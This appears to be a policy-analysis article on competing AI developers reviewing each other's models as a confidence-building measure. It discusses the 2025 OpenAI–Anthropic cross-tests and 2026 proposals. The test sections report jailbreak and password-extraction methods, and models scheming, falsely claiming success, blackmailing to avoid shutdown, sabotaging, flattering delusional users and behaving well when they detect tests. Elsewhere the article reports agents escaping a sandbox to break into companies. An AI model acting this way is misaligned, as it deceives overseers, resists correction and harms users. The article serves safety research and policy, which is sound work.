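# Mutual safety review as a confidence-building measure between competing AI developers

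## Confidence-building measures and the trust that restraint requires

In mutual safety review, competing developers of artificial intelligence (AI) examine each other's models or safety work. Safety work means tests, risk reports, safeguards and alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The idea borrows from arms control, where hostile states have told each other about military exercises in advance and let foreign observers watch. Its supporters hope that a developer willing to accept slower progress if its rivals did the same could use the reviews to find out whether they would.

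Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete to build the most capable models. This competition becomes a race when each company moves faster than it would think wise if it had no rivals. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of them could in theory slow down whenever it liked, but competitors at home and in China, and the prospect of record stock offerings, discourage them from doing so. Restraint means slowing, pausing or limiting the development of more capable AI when a developer could go faster. It puts a developer that tries it alone at a disadvantage, and it may achieve little. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) concedes that a pause by one company would mostly change who the front-runner is.

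In the same essay, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Taken at face value, this describes an assurance problem, in which each side prefers joint restraint but will restrain itself only if it expects the other to. But a few lines later Anthropic calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while the others pause could take the lead. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and it matters a good deal which of them better describes the companies.

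### What a developer would have to believe

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage describes what outsiders need to believe before they can regard a developer as no great danger to others. They must be confident that it will not cause a catastrophe by accident or let someone else cause one by stealing its technology, and that what it publishes about risks and the uses of its models is complete and accurate. They must also be confident that it is not planning deliberate harm, and that if this changed, the signs would show early enough for others to act. Brundage expects developers to cut more corners when evidence for these things is missing, since nobody wants to lose by being careful, and to feel less pressure to rush when it exists.

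A company can test its models thoroughly, report the results honestly and still train the next one as fast as its chips allow. Evidence of careful work is therefore only indirect evidence of restraint. To hold back, a developer also needs to believe that its rival would rather slow down together than win alone, that the rival believes the same about it, and that it would notice if the rival changed course before falling too far behind.

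### Predictability, checking and limits

A confidence-building measure is a step rivals take to make their conduct more predictable to each other. It does not itself limit what they may have or do. The Cold War made such measures popular. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) give as examples hotlines between capitals and invitations to watch exercises that might otherwise look like preparations for an attack.

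An arms-control limit is a promise to restrict something, such as the number of missiles or the size of a training run. Verification means using evidence to check that a party has done what it says. A developer that promises to train nothing larger than its current model for six months has accepted a limit. Inspectors who read its data centres' records to see whether it kept that promise are verifying. If the developer lets a competitor test its models but promises nothing about what it will train next, it has taken a confidence-building measure.

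Published proposals usually include more than one of these. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an international agreement, led by Washington and Beijing, that would cap the size of training runs and restrict hazardous research. They treat verification as a separate part of the agreement because the parties do not trust each other. A letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September calls on the laboratories to jointly negotiate a pacing framework that third parties can verify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also separates verification from limits. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the access of an employee, would make commitments checkable, and agreed limits on the rate of progress would be a further step.

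The literature uses these terms more loosely. Shoker and colleagues list "observation and verification" as one type of confidence-building measure, and a later article, *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024), counts voluntary limits on behaviour as "restrictive" measures. The distinction is still worth keeping because the three can fail separately. For example, a developer can be entirely predictable while still racing, or make a sincere promise that nobody can check.

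### When trust is enough, and when it is not

A simple game shows how much trust restraint requires. Two developers each choose whether to exercise restraint or race, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other's are symmetric. The numbers are invented, but they rank the outcomes as in an assurance problem.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
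|---|---|---|
| **The developer restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **The developer races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint yields 4 if the rival restrains and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 4*p*. Racing yields 3 if the rival restrains and 2 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3. A developer that puts the probability at 60% will therefore race. A rival with the same estimate will race too, and each will get 2, although both would have preferred mutual restraint, which yields 4 each.

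More information could make restraint worthwhile in two ways. It could raise *p*, the probability a developer assigns to its rival also restraining, which is the usual aim of a confidence-building measure. It could also reduce the harm to a developer that restrains alone. If early notice of a rival's change of course raises the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1, the value of *p* needed to justify restraint falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

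If racing alone pays 5 instead of 3, racing pays 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint at every possible value of *p*. Even a developer certain of its rival's restraint would race, taking 5 over 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the race that name. *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2006), a review of Andrew Kydd's book of that title, notes that studies of cooperation between states usually start from the same assumption. If it holds for AI developers, even honest and thorough review cannot produce restraint, because developers would race even without doubts about their rivals. Restraint would require enforcement, with someone able to detect a breach and impose a penalty. A penalty of 2 for racing alone would bring its payoff back down to 3 and the threshold back to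 2/3, but a penalty below 1 would still leave racing the better choice at every value of *p*.

Public statements can't settle which table describes the real companies, since a developer that would race alone has a strong incentive to talk like one that would not. The answer probably also differs between companies. A developer that thinks a reckless race could end in disaster for everyone, itself included, will value winning alone less than one that regards the danger as remote. In what follows, a rival is sincere if racing alone is worth 3 to it and insincere if racing alone is worth 5.

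### What passing a review is worth

In this example, a developer sees a 50% chance that its rival is sincere, assuming for now that a sincere rival will show restraint. That chance is below the threshold, so the developer races. It then reviews the rival's safety work. If 90% of sincere rivals and 30% of insincere ones would pass, then out of 100 of each, 120 would pass, and 90 of those would be sincere. A pass raises the chance that the rival is sincere to 75%, which is enough for the developer to show restraint.

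Suppose instead that the review is easy to fake and 80% of insincere rivals pass. Now 170 of the 200 rivals pass, 90 of them sincere, so a pass raises the probability that a rival is sincere only to 53%. The developer should race exactly as it would have without the review. With these numbers, a pass justifies restraint only if no more than 45% of insincere rivals can pass. The review's value depends much less on how reliably sincere rivals pass than on how hard it is for insincere ones to pass.

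A failure changes the estimate far more than a pass does. In the easy review, 10 sincere and 20 insincere rivals fail, so a failure cuts the chance that a rival is sincere from 50% to 33%. Six passes in a row would raise that chance from 50% to just over 2/3 if each were independent of the last, but a rival that has learned to fake the first review will probably fake the sixth, so repeated passes are probably weaker evidence than that.

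Even the 75% from the harder review is only slightly above the 2/3 that restraint requires. A sincere rival might still race because it doubts the developer, and if the chance of that is above one in nine, the overall chance of restraint falls below 2/3 again. This is the argument for making review mutual. If only one developer is reviewed, it learns nothing about the other, so it still puts the other's sincerity at even odds and races. A rival that can work this out will race as well.

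Intentions can also change after the review, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls the "type shift" problem. The paper is about states, and by restraint it means a country's promise not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of others, but the problem also applies to companies. Chief executives leave, investors lose patience, and a lead that was hypothetical in the spring may be within reach by autumn. The paper also warns that if the gain from breaking a promise later is large enough, an aggressive party will do almost anything to look restrained now. The 30% pass rate should therefore gradually increase as the stakes rise, unless the reviewers look at something that an insincere rival would lose too much by faking.

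### What there is to review

The shallowest material for mutual review is what developers already publish. System cards, the documents that accompany new models, describe intended uses, limitations and test results. Shoker and colleagues warned in 2023 that outsiders struggle to verify them and that adversaries may have reasons to overstate or understate what their models can do. Longer documents have not solved these problems. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Rivals can read such reports without a review arrangement, and even an insincere developer can write a good one.

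Released models are harder to misrepresent because a reviewer can try them. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025. Competitors can tolerate such tests because they show a model's outputs without revealing how its developer built it. Shoker and colleagues stress in their 2024 article that such tests give only a partial view, because no team has time to draw out everything a large model can do. The tests also leave out whatever the developer has chosen to keep internal. Brundage notes that a laboratory could mislead its auditors by choosing which model they see.

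Some of the most worrying behaviour has come from unreleased models, whether in training, in internal use or held back. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies. A competitor with access before release could look for such behaviour while there was still time to act on it. It would also learn how far the rival's best model, released or not, is ahead of or behind its own. A developer that finds itself behind may respond by speeding up, which would defeat the purpose of the review.

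Safety research is harder to separate from performance research, and so harder to share, once AI systems do the research. In 2023 Shoker and colleagues argued that the two are separate lines of research, so rivals could cooperate on safety while keeping their performance work to themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

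A competitor reviewing that project would have plenty to check, since Anthropic says that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models and that humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The reviewer would have to judge whether the agents had solved the problem or only found a way to score well. The review would also have to move at a pace humans can sustain, and Anthropic already finds human code review a bottleneck in its own work. The reviewer would also see how well the rival's agents do research, a skill that is just as useful for building a stronger model.

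Training plans and computing use lie deepest within a developer's operations, and they bear most directly on restraint because they show whether the developer is in fact slowing down. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to help assess training pipelines and processes as well as finished models. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, point out that AI chips are traceable and countable and come from a concentrated supply chain, somewhat like uranium. But uranium enriched for weapons differs measurably from reactor fuel, while computations leave no physical trace, so an inspector in a data centre cannot tell a permitted job from a forbidden one. Nuclear inspectors can also time their visits by estimating how long a state would need to make enough material for a bomb, whereas nobody can estimate the next jump in AI capability that well.

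Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose building the checks into the chips, using a secure processor to monitor each chip's work and block anything that breaks the agreed rules. Until something like that exists, inspectors will need extensive access to check a developer thoroughly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how to confirm that a developer is following its safety case, the argument it makes before building or deploying a system that the risks are acceptable. It concludes that doing so soon would probably require inspectors to read the code directly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers limits on research itself, which are even harder to verify. It finds that verification is helped by the computing power needed to test new ideas and the small number of people who can advance the frontier. Few companies would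 willingly let a competitor read their code or watch what their best researchers do with their chips. A third party could inspect instead, or the sides could share a little at a time, as Brundage suggests, with each step depending on what the other has returned.

### The 2023 workshop

The first detailed attempt by AI companies to adapt confidence-building measures came from a workshop that OpenAI's geopolitics team held with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. The proceedings appeared in August 2023, and Shoker and colleagues included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Their list had these entries:

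- crisis hotlines
- incident sharing
- transparency reports, model cards and system cards
- content provenance and watermarks, which show where a text or image came from
- collaborative red teaming, in which several parties try to make a model misbehave so as to find its weaknesses
- table-top exercises, or rehearsals of a crisis
- sharing of datasets and evaluations

The participants were thinking mainly about states, not about commercial rivals deciding whether to slow down. They worried that a military might misread an AI system's behaviour, or that a forged video might set off a crisis. They saw companies mostly as the owners of the technology, whose help governments would need.

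Workshop participants acknowledged the weaknesses of these measures. During the Chinese balloon crisis of February 2023, the Chinese military declined a hotline call from the US defence secretary. Participants could not say what would count as an AI "incident", or why a company would report one accurately when the report might expose its intellectual property. Voluntary measures are also easy to drop. In their 2024 article, Shoker and colleagues see a benefit in that, because a state that keeps up a measure under strain sends its adversary a signal. They give the example of Russia, which kept sharing information about missile launches with the United States during its invasion of Ukraine.

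Developers have since tried several items on the list. System cards are now routine. Companies have disclosed serious incidents, including the escape of OpenAI's agents, though public announcements after the fact fall well short of the shared database the participants had in mind. Red teaming came first, within days of the proceedings, when several laboratories and the White House let visitors to the DefCon hacking convention probe the laboratories' models. That exercise was open to the public, and the companies learned little about one another from it. Two competitors did not run their own tests on each other's models until 2025.

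## The 2025 tests by OpenAI and Anthropic of each other's released models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results simultaneously on 27 August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, as well as the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which can work with or without such reasoning. All six models were already available to customers. Both companies have since replaced them with newer ones, so the results describe the companies' models as of mid-2025.

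Both companies ran their tests through the programming interfaces that customers use to connect their own software to a model. OpenAI (2025) reports that each side relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the model, such as filters, because they would have interfered with the tests. This let the testers see how the model itself behaved. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison, according to *Jailbreak or drug lab?*, an article on the German technology site heise. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic left out o3-pro, a more powerful version of o3, because it did not work with the interface that Anthropic's tools best supported.

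Each company used its own tests. OpenAI mostly examined whether Claude followed its rules and told the truth under pressure, while Anthropic mostly looked for harmful things a model might do if it had the chance. Both deliberately built extreme situations, so failure rates in these tests are a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

### OpenAI's tests of Claude

OpenAI first tested whether models follow the instruction hierarchy, the order of priority among the instructions a model receives. A business that builds on a model gives it standing instructions, called a system prompt, which should override a user's later requests. OpenAI put a password in the system prompt and tried to extract it, for instance by requesting an acrostic poem that spelled it out. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly. In a harder version with secret phrases, the Claude models did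 as well as o3 and o4-mini or slightly better.

The Claude models also slightly outperformed o3 when simulated users spent several turns trying to talk the models out of their standing instructions. But human testers had found those lines of attack by working on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude, which may have had other weaknesses that nobody was looking for. Some of the responses counted as failures were also good behaviour. For example, every model that had been told to speak only in verse switched to prose when a user described a possibly fatal allergic reaction.

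A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into giving help it was trained to refuse. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, such as translating it, encoding it or claiming to have permission. It then scored each model on the tenth of attempts that drew the most harmful answers. The reasoning models, including Claude, resisted most attacks, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse. Claude was most vulnerable to questions in the past tense. For example, it would refuse to give effective ways to promote racism but would list ways that had worked historically.

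Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read through the errors and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automated grader. In one case, a landlord wanted help hiding his prejudice against some tenants. Opus 4 replied with advice about credit checks and fair housing law, and the grader marked this as a successful jailbreak.

OpenAI also told the models to act as maths tutors who guide students without giving away the answer. Sonnet 4 without reasoning did much better than Opus 4 with reasoning. The most effective attack, which fooled all but one model, was a calm message from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor evaluating the lesson. OpenAI's models accept an extra layer of developer instructions that Claude lacked, and OpenAI left it out to make the comparison fairer. With that layer, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75, so the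 comparison understated how well OpenAI's models would resist such attacks in actual products.

OpenAI tested for hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact, by asking factual questions with web browsing disabled. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of them. On questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also many more false ones. On a second set of short questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers. The models differed mainly in how willing they were to guess.

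The last group of tests concerned scheming, in which a model acts against its instructions or its users' interests and may lie about it afterwards. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI systems, had built 13 simulated workplaces, and OpenAI ran every model 100 times in each. In one, the model could get access to a powerful tool only by promising not to use it, and then found that using it would produce a much better result. In another, the model faced an impossible programming task and could falsely report success.

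Average rates of scheming stayed below 25% for every model, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did worse. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models, even though it had designed nearly all the scenarios to catch its own smaller reasoning models. But it found o3 easier to monitor, because o3 usually wrote plainly in its reasoning that it planned to lie. Opus 4 did much the same thing but tended to avoid such language.

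### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic automated much of its testing. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, agents built on Claude generated thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Another agent ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, each lasting about 100 turns. Anthropic's researchers also hand-built some scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak documents.

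The models differed most in their willingness to cooperate with misuse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or either Claude model to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* adds that the system prompt encouraged the models to comply, and that a direct request was usually enough. Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. Opus 4 resisted more than the GPT models but sometimes helped. o3's caution also led it to refuse legitimate requests in about 4% of extreme cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

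Anthropic also tested for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and was concerned about it in every model except o3. In the worst conversations, a model first challenged a user's delusions but later supported them. This was most common in Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 congratulated one simulated user who had stopped taking psychiatric medication and believed that streetlights went out when he walked beneath them. o3 also lapsed at times, and IBTimes UK describes a conversation in which it went along with a cancer patient's belief that an oncologist was poisoning them for a criminal conspiracy.

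To test for self-preservation, Anthropic gave the models strong reason to expect being shut down and a clear opportunity to blackmail the person in charge. Every model attempted blackmail at least sometimes, with rates of 9% for o3 and 1% for o4-mini. Anthropic designed the scenarios around Claude's known tendencies, so they may have been less likely to prompt blackmail from OpenAI's models. The low rate for o4-mini is therefore only weak evidence that it was safer.

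Anthropic also measured how well the models could carry out sabotage without being noticed. The Claude models succeeded more often, mainly because they were better at long tasks in general. After adjusting for that difference, Anthropic found that o4-mini was relatively good at sabotage. So even a safety test revealed something about how far one developer's best model is ahead of or behind a rival's. In this case it disclosed little, since anyone with an account could have made the same comparison.

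Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the conversations, which could have biased the results. It also ran most tests in a text format that OpenAI does not recommend for its models, which may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. Anthropic still found that o3 behaved better than Opus 4, its own flagship at the time, on most of what it measured. This is its most credible finding because it went against Anthropic's own model.

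### What the companies learned and changed

The exercise mostly confirmed what OpenAI already knew. Its own tests had already shown that reasoning models were more robust, and it said the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched problems it was working on. It credited Anthropic with testing scenarios outside its own usual priorities, such as those about whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. It concluded that more standardised testing software would make future rounds easier, and suggested that government institutes in the United States and Britain were well placed to help with this.

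Anthropic described the benefits more directly, saying in a passage that heise quotes that OpenAI's findings helped it see the limits of its own models and that testing OpenAI's models helped it improve its tools.

In its report, OpenAI cites GPT-5 as evidence of progress because it was less sycophantic than its predecessors and harder to misuse. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, only weeks after the tests, and says that reducing sycophancy was already a major effort, so Anthropic's findings can hardly account for much of the improvement. Anthropic later released two free tools for testing models automatically, Petri in October 2025 and Bloom in December, according to the list on its *Alignment Science Blog*. The tests may have contributed to these tools, though the list does not connect them. The improvement to Anthropic's tools seems to be the only change that either company has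 publicly credited to the tests.

### The dispute over access to Claude

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude on 29 July (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI's Access to Claude Model*), after the tests had finished but before the results came out. The news became public on 1 August. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) recounts that Anthropic had discovered OpenAI's engineers using its programming tool, Claude Code, shortly before the release of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model, and a spokesman called OpenAI's conduct a "direct violation". OpenAI replied that companies across the industry evaluate rival systems to measure their own progress and improve safety.

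Anthropic said that OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that both companies said the dispute was unrelated to their joint exercise. They published together four weeks later despite the public quarrel, which is some evidence that each could count on the other to finish what it had agreed to.

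However, the exception for safety work is hard to police. An engineer who gives Claude and an unreleased model the same programming tasks learns which is better, whatever the stated purpose. Access was also unequal. OpenAI could compare GPT-5 with Claude before releasing it, while the exchange gave Anthropic only the models that GPT-5 was about to replace.

### How hard the tests were to pass

Neither company set a pass mark, and every model did something worrying, so nobody can calculate what share of insincere developers would have passed. In the earlier example, a pass justified restraint only if no more than 45% of insincere developers could pass. The 2025 tests were probably much too easy to meet that limit. A developer that intends to race still wants its products to refuse to help terrorists and to keep customers' secrets, because failures lead to lawsuits and lost business. It would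 do most of the work needed to pass even without a review.

A good score for one model is also poor evidence of what its developer's managers would do if they had a chance to win a race, because models from the same company can differ widely. OpenAI's o3 performed best in many of Anthropic's tests, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were among the models most likely to help with misuse. On misuse, o3 was closer to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 than to either of them.

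A model that recognises a review can also pass it more easily. OpenAI saw both Opus 4 and o3 conclude, without any hint, that they were probably in a test, and it warns that this may have affected their behaviour. In a later evaluation of newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all of them could reliably distinguish its test scenarios from real use when asked to. A developer could exploit this ability by training a model to behave well whenever it detects a test. An honest developer could also benefit unintentionally and might then believe that its model was safer than it was.

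Some parts of the exercise would have been harder to fake. Each reviewer was a competitor with good reason to find faults, tested the models with some safeguards relaxed, and published what it found. OpenAI had to accept a public report from Anthropic that OpenAI's models had helped to plan attacks. A careless developer would have had good reason to refuse those terms, but a careful one that meant to race could have accepted them, since its plans were not open to inspection.

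As a confidence-building measure, the exercise made each company's testing somewhat more predictable to the other. Each saw how the other looks for dangerous behaviour, and each published unflattering results about its own models. But they reviewed only released models, and neither examined the other's safety research or training plans.

A company can do much of this testing without an agreement. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran simulations of harmful behaviour on its own models and on those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (Anthropic, 2026). The 2025 arrangement differed in that the two companies relaxed safeguards for the tests and each examined the other's models.

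No similar exchange between leading developers appears to have been completed since the 2025 tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies reached the contract stage of a plan to do so in 2026 before it collapsed. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in September it had been working on safety with the other two companies for several weeks, but companies can do this without giving each other access to their models.

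## The 2026 plans for rivals to test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic discussed another round of tests in 2026, this time under a legally binding contract. The talks came before that summer's break-ins by OpenAI's agents, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. A short Chinese summary of that article, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, reports that both companies' lawyers took part and gives the main terms. Each company would run a series of tests on the other's models through the programming interface, looking for weaknesses and possible dangers. The tests would cover only models already on the market, and each side promised to keep none of the other's data.

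Like the 2025 tests, the new agreement would have covered only released models, so it would not have given either company deeper access. But a binding contract could have specified what testers were allowed to do. In 2025, Anthropic could not easily tell OpenAI's safety evaluations of Claude from product research. A contract could have defined a safety evaluation and let Anthropic sue if OpenAI's engineers did anything else.

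The promise to keep no data might have made the tests worse. In 2025, OpenAI reread answers to catch an automated grader's mistakes. A tester that has deleted the answers can't do this, or defend a finding that the other company disputes. The effect would depend on whether "data" included transcripts and scores.

Neither company appears to have announced an agreement, and it is unclear why. Ehsan writes that they abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", but the phrase comes from The AI Daily Brief, a podcast summarising other people's reporting. The Information reported in its headline that the companies "neared" a deal, which is consistent with this account but doesn't explain why the deal fell through. According to the headline in 华尔街见闻, they were still negotiating. The talks may simply have lapsed. The Information suggests that OpenAI, which was rethinking its approach to safety in September,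 could return to the idea.

### Musk's proposal

Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX, wants a much larger group of companies to test each other's models before release. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he first proposed this in an interview with The Economist in July 2026. The leading companies would hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, and each would give the others a week or two with a new model before releasing it. That way, he said, "competitors can keep each other honest". The government would act only if a company reported a security problem that the developer was not fixing. Musk doubted that an official without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was fit for release. He wanted the arrangement to start immediately because he considered even six months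 a long delay at the industry's pace.

The calls would add little, because Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that xAI has not joined. But the forum's members do not show each other unreleased models, so early access would be new.

Musk returned to the idea in September at the All-In Summit, a conference in Los Angeles. He named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese developers, according to Abdullahi's *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (2026). *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺”* (东方财富网, 2026) reports that he considered China's participation indispensable and wanted the scheme to become global soon. In *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, an abridged Chinese transcript by 李, Musk argues that developers stop seeing their own mistakes, much as authors do when they proofread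 their own books. He adds that a model its developer has tuned to a particular test may have learned only to pass that test, and that several teams with different tools are more likely to notice.

It is unclear whose tests the companies would use. Abdullahi describes a shared "test harness", a common set of evaluations, while in the transcript Musk wants each company to bring its own tests. If everyone uses the same tests, developers will soon know them and can train their models to pass. Musk also suggested making the testing software open source, which would make this even easier. Private tests that change each round would be much harder for an insincere developer to prepare for. Companies could get some of the benefit of openness by publishing the software but keeping the test scenarios secret.

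Musk's plan would leave every company free to train its next model as fast as it liked. Huamani and Chan count him among the industry leaders who said in September that AI development needed to slow down, because he had publicly agreed with Amodei. But at the summit he said he had meant only that AI had become very dangerous.

### What a rival would see

| | The draft contract | Musk's plan |
|---|---|---|
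| **Testers** | OpenAI and Anthropic | Leading American and Chinese developers |
| **Models** | Those already on sale | New models a week or two before release |
| **Protection against copying** | A promise to keep no data | Logs of what the testers do |
| **Unreleased models with no release planned** | Hidden | Hidden |
| **Pace of training** | Hidden | Hidden |

Under the contract, a tester would discover a serious problem only after customers had started using the model. Musk's plan would leave time to stop the release. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify them and nobody can recall them once they are released. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes one such model, China's Kimi K3, which reached frontier-level performance in the summer of 2026.

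A week or two is a short time to test a rival's model. OpenAI and Anthropic spent June and part of July on the 2025 tests, and each had only the other's models to examine. In the month before Musk's first interview appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all released new models. If each had given one model to the other three, the four companies would have had twelve reviews to finish in a month, three each. With Meta and two Chinese developers in the group, seven releases would have required 42 reviews.

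Both plans also cover only models that a developer intends to sell. Anthropic at first refused to release its Mythos model to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Under Musk's plan, Anthropic would not have had to show Mythos to a rival while it held the model back. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation, and a developer may run such evaluations long before it plans a release. A company that kept its strongest models in-house to speed up its research could pass every review without showing rivals the models that mattered most to the race.

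Testing a finished model also reveals little about the pace of training. A tester can measure the model's capabilities but cannot tell from its answers whether the developer is already training a larger one. According to Fortune (2026), the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify that a slowdown is happening.

Under Musk's plan, rivals would learn a little earlier how good a developer's next model is. Musk agreed when the summit host suggested that the tests could also reveal whether companies were exaggerating their abilities. A developer that discovered it was behind could cut its own safety tests short to launch a nearly finished model sooner, though it could hardly train a better one in a week or two.

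### Copying and trade secrets

A tester might use its access for distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Ehsan points out that anyone who can send a model questions can collect the outputs needed for this. When the summit host raised the risk of theft, Musk replied that everything the testers did would be logged, so distillation should be easy to spot.

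He is probably right about the crude cases, since a tester that ran a million ordinary programming tasks would stand out. But safety testing also produces a lot of traffic. OpenAI's jailbreak test in 2025 alone used some 1,200 prompts per model. Most of those prompts would make poor training material because they try to provoke bad behaviour. But a test of whether a model can break into computers consists of hard technical problems, and a competitor would like to have the answers.

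The logs also cover only the developer's own system, so they cannot show whether the tester deleted the answers or trained on them. The draft contract addressed this with the promise to keep no data, which the developer would have had to take on trust. The two safeguards would work better together, since a contract would give a developer grounds to sue and the logs might provide some of the evidence.

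Letting rivals test released models adds little risk of copying, because a company that wants to distil one can already try through an ordinary account, even if the terms of use forbid it. Musk's plan would give a copier a head start of only a week or two. The risk would be greater if testers got more access than customers do, for example to a model with some of its safeguards relaxed, as in 2025.

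Chinese participation would make agreement harder. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a bill that would let AI companies share certain information without breaking antitrust law, including information about Chinese companies' attempts to extract their data (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). It is hard to imagine American developers warning each other about such attempts while giving Chinese competitors early access to their models.

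Trade secrets are a harder problem than distillation because the tests are meant to find where a model fails. Ehsan argues that the developer gives information about its model's abilities, safeguards and weaknesses to the company best equipped to exploit it. This harms the developer commercially right away, while the safety benefit is spread widely. Limiting testers to the programming interface would at least keep the developer's methods hidden.

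OpenAI and Anthropic have turned to some of the same banks for their stock offerings, and Inside Retail reports that executives at both companies pressed the banks for information about the other's plans. Some of the banks responded by putting barriers between their deal teams. A developer could likewise separate the staff who test a rival's model from those who build its own products. But it would have less reason than a bank to enforce the separation, because a bank that leaks may lose a client, while the developer would gain an advantage if its testers talked to their colleagues.

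### Liability for ignoring a warning

Musk sees legal liability as a strength of his plan. Ehsan quotes him as saying that if a company released a model after a rival had warned about it, "the liability in that case would be enormous". Anyone the model later harmed could use a written warning as evidence that the company knew of the risk. Companies would therefore have a reason to heed their rivals' warnings even if no regulator could block a release.

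Ehsan expects the same liability to keep companies away, because the first to join acquires a paper trail that those staying out avoid. Even a laboratory that believes in testing between rivals can decline to join once its lawyers have weighed the risks. Ehsan concludes that the arrangement almost certainly cannot stay voluntary, because only a rule binding every company would remove the advantage of staying out.

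Such a rule would face resistance. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), New York Assembly member Alex Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

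The companies that liability deters may include some that would have ignored the warnings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a member expects one justified warning a year, that releasing a model despite a warning costs an average of 10 in lawsuits, and that membership is worth 2 in goodwill and useful findings. A careful company that ignores one justified warning in twenty expects to lose 0.5 in lawsuits, so it joins, while a reckless company that ignores half of them expects to lose 5 and stays out. Joining would then be good evidence that a company takes care over its releases, and better evidence than passing the 2025 tests.

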